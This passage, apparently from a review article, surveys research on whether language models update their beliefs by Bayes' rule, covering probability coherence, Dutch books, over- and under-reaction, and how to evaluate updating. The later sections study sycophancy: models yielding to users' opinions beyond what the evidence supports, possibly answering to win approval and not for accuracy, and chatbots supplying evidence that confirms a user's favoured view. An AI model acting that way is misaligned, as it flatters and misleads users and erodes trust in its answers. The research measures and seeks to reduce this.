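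Without reasoning, the models soon drifted far from their own reference posteriors, and the weaker ones hardly ever identified the animal. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning. These reference posteriors are a less reliable standard than the one in ProteinWorld. Multiplying the answers treats them as independent once we know the animal, but a model that is unsure whether bears live near water may be unsure about the fish for the same reason. The procedure also adds new candidates during the game, which conditioning doesn't allow.

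The designers of earlier systems assumed that language models could not reliably compute a whole posterior. One such system, BED-LLM, uses the model only to estimate small pieces of the calculation, such as the probability that an otter swims, and does the rest outside the model. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a reasoning model told to carry out the procedure itself. The reasoning model identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM, and sometimes more often.

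### The same question in another conversation

An agent whose credences break the laws of probability can't be conditioning on anything, so Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books. They asked three models for probabilities in 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions about politics, markets and technology. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and someone who isn't a Democrat a 55% chance. A bettor could sell it a ticket on each, paying $1 if it won, for a total of $1.05 and pay out exactly $1 whoever became president. The model also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

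When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, they broke the rule being tested more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they answered the questions in a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of the 30.

The figures for separate conversations probably overstate the problem. The models' outputs are partly random, so a model may answer the same question differently each time, and the test counts any difference, however small. Some pairs of questions also don't cover every possible outcome. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still be its head on 1 January 2027. If he might resign, those probabilities should add up to less than 1. But a gap like the one for the Donbass is too large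 to dismiss for these reasons.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) also describes contradictions between forecasts as usual when a model makes each one separately. Each forecast comes with its own evidence and reasoning, and the paper proposes having the model reason over all of it together. This could improve accuracy as well as consistency, because evidence found for one question is often relevant to others.

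### Predicting a coin

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted a method that the psychologists Phillips and Edwards used in the 1960s, in which people saw poker chips drawn one at a time from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. They tested seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, a model sees 100 tosses of a coin, one by one, and predicts the next toss after each. The reference is a Bayesian who begins with an even prior over every possible bias. After t tosses with h heads, she gives heads a probability of

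(h + 1) / (t + 2)

After 75 heads in 100 tosses, for example, she gives heads 76/102, or about 0.745.

Each coin had a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of heads. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models told the coins apart better, but their predictions were often too extreme, near 0 or 1. Giving the tosses in a single message instead of one at a time changed the predictions, mostly for the smaller models.

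The larger models may have been choosing the likelier outcome instead of reporting their credence in heads. Samanta and colleagues prompt the model to predict the next flip, and treat the probability it gives to the answer "heads" as its credence. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that had the bias exactly right and always made the best prediction would put nearly all its probability on "heads", so it would appear to have over-reacted.

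A second task has fewer such problems. The model is given 50 film ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types, and predicts how that user will rate another film. The reference Bayesian calculation uses how often each type gives each number of stars, while the model is given only each type's average rating, so some gap between their predictions is inevitable. Larger models were better at recognising the user's type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Telling a model to assume that the user belonged to the type it had given the highest probability sometimes helped. The other two tasks, about medical urgency and blame in personal disputes, have no exact posterior to compare with.

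In other experiments, models give too much weight to the first evidence they see. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was more than 70% confident after a single piece of evidence in 46% of runs on one set of questions, compared with 13% for the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests models' updates without a reference posterior. If an agent updates by conditioning, her current credence equals the average of the credences she might move to, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before the racing tip, for instance, her credence of 0.5 was the average of the 0.8 and 0.2 she might move to. The models failed this test on every dataset, and they erred by over-reacting. The first batch of data seemed to overwrite most of their priors, and later updates were closer to the right size.

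### How far the odds move

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised a measure that compares the size of many updates at once, using the model's own numbers. One of their examples concerns someone's favourite author. They take the probabilities that a model gives to the words "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" before and after the text mentions that this person prefers social observers. They also reverse the order, and take the probability of the words about social observers after a text that names each author. For each pair of options they calculate

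expected update = log(likelihood ratio)

observed update = log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation. For a Bayesian, the two updates would always be equal, so the correlation would be 1. The slope, which is how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update, would also be 1.

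| Largest model tested in each family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. All the models had at most 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text.

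The coefficient doesn't measure tempering. A model that always moved the log odds by a third of the right amount would have a coefficient of 1, so the slope matters too. All the slopes were well below 1. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3. Measurement noise may partly explain the low slopes. The slope equals the coefficient times the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to the spread of the expected ones. For Qwen 2.5, the observed updates were about 65% as spread out as the expected ones, and the rest of the shortfall came from imperfect correlation. The probability of a phrase is also a doubtful measure of belief, because it depends on how natural the wording is.

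Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used the same coefficient in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, with likelihoods fixed from outside. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games against an opponent that was one of two types, which differed in how likely they were to choose each move. The models also played a form of poker and a game about finding a hidden impostor. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for their credences and also fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the hidden facts from the network's internal activity.

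The probes' estimates were usually more accurate than what the models wrote. In the early rounds they also followed Bayes' rule more closely, but their coefficient fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two. For Llama, the slope started near 1 then fell, so the opponent's later moves had too little effect.

The models also made poor use of what they had learned. In about 95% of repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy. Llama's play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Best replies to the estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

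Sobotka and colleagues found that a simple predictor given only the list of past moves could estimate the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe could. The model had this information but may never have formed a belief from it, so the probe's result doesn't show that the model ignored an accurate belief. However, the models also earned less than they would have by choosing the best reply to the credences they wrote down, a comparison that involves no probe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can also do the opposite and act on the beliefs it reports, even when those beliefs break the laws of probability.

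In another poker experiment, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) compared 1,084 beliefs reported by Llama 3.1 70B with two exact posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the posterior based only on the cards. The paper also reports severe base-rate neglect.

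No single departure from Bayes' rule fits all of these results. Qwen 2.5 models under-reacted to remarks about authors, but the larger ones seemed to over-react to coin flips. A fixed correction, such as raising every likelihood to the same power, would therefore help on some tasks and do harm on others.

### When the exact calculation does worse

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that departing from Bayes' rule can be an advantage. They compared several ways for a model to take account of evidence and scored each by its information processing gap, which is its deviation from a Bayesian update. According to Filbry and colleagues, the Bayesian reference in that work is the product of the model's own prior and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods came close to this reference, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model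 had learned in training. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are misspecified. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two illnesses and rates each of two symptoms as four times as likely under the first. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 16 to 1 for the first illness, or a probability of 0.94. But if the symptoms nearly always occur together, the second adds almost no evidence, and the correct probability is about 0.8. A model that gives 0.8 when shown the whole case is right to depart from its own stated likelihoods.

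A Bayesian can reply that conditioning with the correct likelihoods gives 0.8. The direct answer may reflect knowledge about the symptoms that the model leaves out when asked about them one at a time. If so, the direct answer beats a calculation with bad inputs, and only a test with likelihoods set independently of the model could show whether it also departs from Bayes' rule when the inputs are good. This reply doesn't help someone who has only the model's stated likelihoods. They should use the direct answer if it has done better in similar cases.

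Calculating an estimate from a model's separate answers can also work better than asking for it directly. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tested whether models' estimates for a population agree with their estimates for the groups that make it up. They often didn't, and combining the group estimates was more accurate than asking about the whole population. One possible reason for the difference is that errors partly cancel in a weighted average, whereas multiplying likelihoods counts the same mistake again with every related piece of evidence.

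*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* reports small experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind these models, were less likely than a Bayesian to settle on a single hypothesis when given prompts unlike those in their training. The paper compares this behaviour to tempering and suggests that it may help when the model is misspecified. However, in the example where no hypothesis described the coin, tempering only delayed the agent's certainty in a false one.

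### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Developers can also train a model to update more like a Bayesian. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). A simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. There are 624 possible users, so a program can compute the exact posterior over their preferences from a uniform prior. Every user appears equally often, which matches that prior, so conditioning is best by construction for these simulated users.

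Qiu and colleagues trained three open models in two ways, using examples either from an assistant that always recommended the right flight or from the exact Bayesian, whose recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
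| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian's answers | 57 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Exact Bayesian | 58 | 81 |

Most of the original models learned little or nothing after the first round, even when prompted to reason. Training on the Bayesian's answers helped all three models more than training on the right answers. This is probably because the Bayesian's guess depends only on what the assistant has seen, while the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the assistant has had no chance to learn. Copying that answer would therefore teach little about how to use evidence.

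The training also carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, Gemma's score rose from 37% to 66%, compared with 53% after training on right answers. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, it rose from 54% to 73%. An exact Bayesian model would be hard to write down for the shopping task, because the possible preferences are too many and too varied.

With 500 real users, the trained models did better than the exact Bayesian they had learned from. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness to noise, since people didn't always choose the flights that matched their stated preferences. The Bayesian judged each set of preferences by whether it was compatible with the user's choices, so a careless choice counted against the user's true preferences. If people chose carelessly one time in ten, only 59% of them would get through five rounds without a careless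 choice. The Bayesian's even prior was also wrong for people, who tend to like cheap flights. The original models seemed to reflect this tendency already, as they did well with real users from the start, although they didn't improve over the rounds. A fairer comparison would use a Bayesian whose prior favours low prices and whose likelihoods allow for careless choices.

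## Language models told they are wrong, and what a test of updating should measure

In the flight-booking task, a user's choices were evidence about what the user liked. When a user tells a language model that its answer is wrong, that is also evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and a user who is right 60% of the time about such claims denies it. The denial is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds should fall from 4 to 2.67 and the credence to 0.73.

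If the user repeats the denial twice and the model treats each repetition as independent evidence, the odds fall to 4 × (2/3)³ = 1.19, a credence of 0.54. One more repetition would lower the credence to 0.44, and the model would change its answer. The drop to 0.54 would be justified if three people had each checked the claim separately, but not when one person says the same thing three times.

So a model that stays at 0.8 has ignored some evidence, and one that drops to 0.54 has over-reacted. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users too readily. In terms of updating, sycophancy is the part of the change that the user's statement doesn't support, which here is the drop from 0.73 to 0.54.

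Evidence can also be partly repeated. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two independent stories. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali built a test from such cases in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Two sources each give three reports on a yes-or-no question, every report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt states how strongly the errors within a source are correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

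A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. This is exactly right only for copies. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their mean squared distance from the exact posterior rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in 165 of 744 problems and ended up closer to the exact posterior by 0.014.

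### The user or somebody else

An opinion might change a model's answer because it is the user's, or it might have the same effect whoever holds it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects with three versions of each prompt. All three ask how probable an outcome is, given some evidence. The first contains no opinion, the second adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and the third says that the user believes it. The questions are about how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an action in a story is moral, and whether some behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

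The table shows how far the opinion shifted the log odds. A shift of 0.69 doubles the odds.

| Model | A named person believes it | Extra shift if the user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

For GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the shift would have occurred whoever held the opinion. Anyone comparing only the first and third prompts would have counted all of it as sycophancy. Even with all three prompts, sycophancy isn't fully separated from justified updating. The user's opinion deserves some extra weight if the user knows more than a stranger would, and a model that gives both opinions the same weight may be giving both too much.

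Atwell and colleagues also ask each model for its prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior with Bayes' rule, and check whether the user's opinion moves the model's answer towards that posterior or away from it. The opinion increased the error when the answer was already too high, and usually reduced it when the answer was too low, which they regard as being right for the wrong reason. The first result was guaranteed, because they looked at cases where the opinion raised an answer that was already too high. Their calculated posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to assuming that the opinion is not evidence. By that standard, it would be an error for the model in the opening example to move from 0.8 to 0.73.

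They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that best matched its own calculated posteriors. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a named person rose from about zero to 0.66. The sum of the two fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, so much of the drop in the extra shift came from the model shifting more for a named person.

### Confident until contradicted

If a test states how reliable the source of an opinion is, its reference posterior can include that opinion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions that offered two possible latitudes for a city. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose one, then received advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy. Half the prompts showed Gemma its first answer and half hid it, which experimenters can't do with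 people because people remember what they said.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. On a question with two options, a Bayesian switches only if her confidence in her first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched even when its confidence was much higher than that.

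| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking, because advice that is right half the time on such a question is worth nothing.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. With no advice, it made Gemma overconfident by 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information. After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. The two errors partly cancelled. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and 0.09 too high with it visible. The answer is always visible in an ordinary conversation, so a test that used only ordinary conversations would have shown slight overconfidence and missed the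 over-reaction to opposing advice.

### Two mistakes with the same result

Over-reaction can also come from giving the prior too little weight. In Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, the formula for how a model responds to a suggested answer amounts to

new odds = (old odds)^k × factor for the suggestion

A Bayesian has k = 1. On arithmetic problems, all nine models measured had k between 0.20 and 0.65, which is equivalent to tempering the prior instead of the likelihood.

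In the opening example, k = 0.4 turns prior odds of 4 into 1.74. A single denial then reduces them to 1.16, a credence of 0.54. A model that uses the full prior but counts the denial three times also ends at 0.54. One question therefore can't distinguish these mistakes, but a second question with a different prior can. Starting from 0.5, the model that neglects its prior would move to 0.40 and the one that triple-counts to 0.23.

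Kawada and Kellis also asked the models to check suggested answers separately. On one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer in the check still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was suggested, so better checking alone would not have helped them.

Misleading context can also change answers that a model gives consistently. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy to 33.8%. A Bayesian who thought the other agents were well informed might also have changed her answer, so the drop measures over-reaction only if those agents deserved little weight.

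### Yielding less and learning less

Newer models differ greatly in how far they follow the user. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) gave 18 models prompts that implied different degrees of belief in a claim, and removed any prompt that offered new evidence. The score is the percentage of the user's shift in log odds that shows up in the model's answer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, so if the user's implied belief went from neutral to 0.9, an answer that started at 0.5 would rise to about 0.65. Claude Fable 5 scored 1. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, GLM-5.2's score rose to 70 and Claude Fable 5's to 19.

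As Botas and colleagues warn, a model that never changed its answer would also do well on this test. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a trade-off between resisting users and accepting corrections from reliable sources. In their tests, either the user or a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook, contradicted a model's answer, and the contradiction was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Prompts that warned the models about sycophancy reduced both rates, although the warnings mentioned only users.

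Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. Training on both kinds of example reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it.

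These remedies reduce the weight given to every message, although only some messages were given too much. A model that gives in also harms a user who updates correctly on what it says. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a Bayesian user tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours, and the chatbot replies with evidence generated as if that hypothesis were true. If she treats the reply as independent evidence, she will tend to become more confident in that hypothesis without getting closer to the truth.

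### Three yardsticks

Tests of updating use three measures: coherence with the model's own stated probabilities, closeness to a reference posterior, and results such as forecast scores or decision payoffs.

These can disagree about a single answer. Suppose the model's starting credence of 0.8 in the opening example is correct, but its estimate of its users' accuracy is too low. The estimate is 60%, but the users have the relevant document open and are right 90% of the time. After a denial, the correct odds are 4 × 1/9 = 0.44, which is a credence of 0.31. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the model bets $1 on the claim at even money whenever its credence is above 0.5.

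| Credence after the denial | Distance from its own stated numbers | Distance from the correct posterior | Average Brier penalty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 | −$0.38 |
| 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −$0.38 |
| 0.31 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.21 | $0 |

The model in the first row is coherent, but it predicts worse than the one that counted the denial three times. Both models would make the same bet, because both credences are above 0.5. If users really were right 60% of the time, the coherent model would predict better, with a penalty of 0.20 against 0.23.

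Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, found the same conflict in practice when they tested two systems, Jev and Kev, on 1,000 small problems with exact posteriors. Kev's probabilities were closer to the exact ones overall, but the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for Jev. Jev's incoherence still affected its decisions. For an event with an exact probability of 0.69, it gave 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in another. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, Jev should decline based on the 0.84 estimate but answer based on the 0.97 estimate. Given the exact probability, the expected penalty for answering is 0.31.

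Language models that give more coherent probabilities are often more accurate too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee against each set of answers. Ranking the models by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But they point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

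A coherence test can also fail a model for having a bad prior. An agent who conditions expects her credence to stay the same on average, so *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' starting beliefs predicted how those beliefs would change. When models reasoned step by step, beliefs that started high tended to rise further in 51 of 54 set-ups. In forecasting, more predictable changes went with worse Brier scores. But an agent who conditions correctly can still fail this test if her prior is too cautious. Suppose she starts at 0.6 on claims that are true 80% of the time and at 0.4 on claims that are true 20% of the time. If she then conditions on a source that is right 80% of the time, her average credence will move predictably from 0.6 to 0.67 and from 0.4 to 0.33.

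### Before calling a departure an error

An evaluator first needs to know how much evidence the message provided. Shapira and colleagues note that Bayes' rule would determine how far a model should update if we knew its initial confidence and how informative the source was, but that in ordinary conversation we usually know neither. The evaluator also has to consider why the message was sent, as in the Monty Hall problem. A user who objects to every answer to see what happens has given no evidence, while an objection from someone who objects only when she is sure is stronger evidence than her overall record suggests.

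A test of updating should also measure the model's credence before the message and how much its answers vary when the same request is repeated. When Chen and Li sent Jev the same request twice, its probabilities differed by an average of 0.019, so a difference of that size may be noise. The test also needs several questions with different priors to distinguish neglect of the prior from over-reaction to the evidence.

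A model's answers may also serve a goal other than accuracy, such as winning users' approval. In that case, the model could update correctly and still give a dishonest answer, which would call for a different remedy. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by telling models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief influenced them about as much as before. This suggests that the problem is more in how models weigh evidence than in flattery, at least on factual questions.

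Finally, the evaluator should be able to name a better answer that the model could have reached with the information it had. A model that departs from its stated likelihoods may be using knowledge those numbers leave out, as with the two symptoms that nearly always occur together. An update can also be reasonable even if the answer turns out to be false. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes supports a false answer.

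### Why Bayes' rule is still the default

These requirements are demanding, but evaluators can't always wait to see which models predict best instead. Many questions, including the moral judgements in *BASIL*, never get an agreed answer, and the outcomes of long-range forecasts arrive too late to help. Even outcomes that arrive quickly are noisy. From the same 100 cases, Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 of the 105 pairs of models apart by coherence, but only 32 by Brier score. Coherence is not the same as accuracy, so testing it is no substitute for scoring forecasts, but it does make problems easier to find. A poor score on one forecast may be bad luck, whereas a departure from Bayes' rule shows the size and direction of the error, if the inputs are right.

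Used alone, the default is easy to satisfy in useless ways, since a model could treat every user's word as worthless, never change its mind, and stay coherent. Evaluators can catch this by including some questions with known posteriors and by checking the model's inputs against outcomes where they have them. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and assumes that users who deny it are right 60% of the time. If such users were right 90% of the time in past records, the developer should correct the model's figure, and Bayes' rule will then lower the probability to 0.31 after a denial. Training the model to over-react to every denial would also improve its answers to these users, but it would make its answers to everyone else worse.
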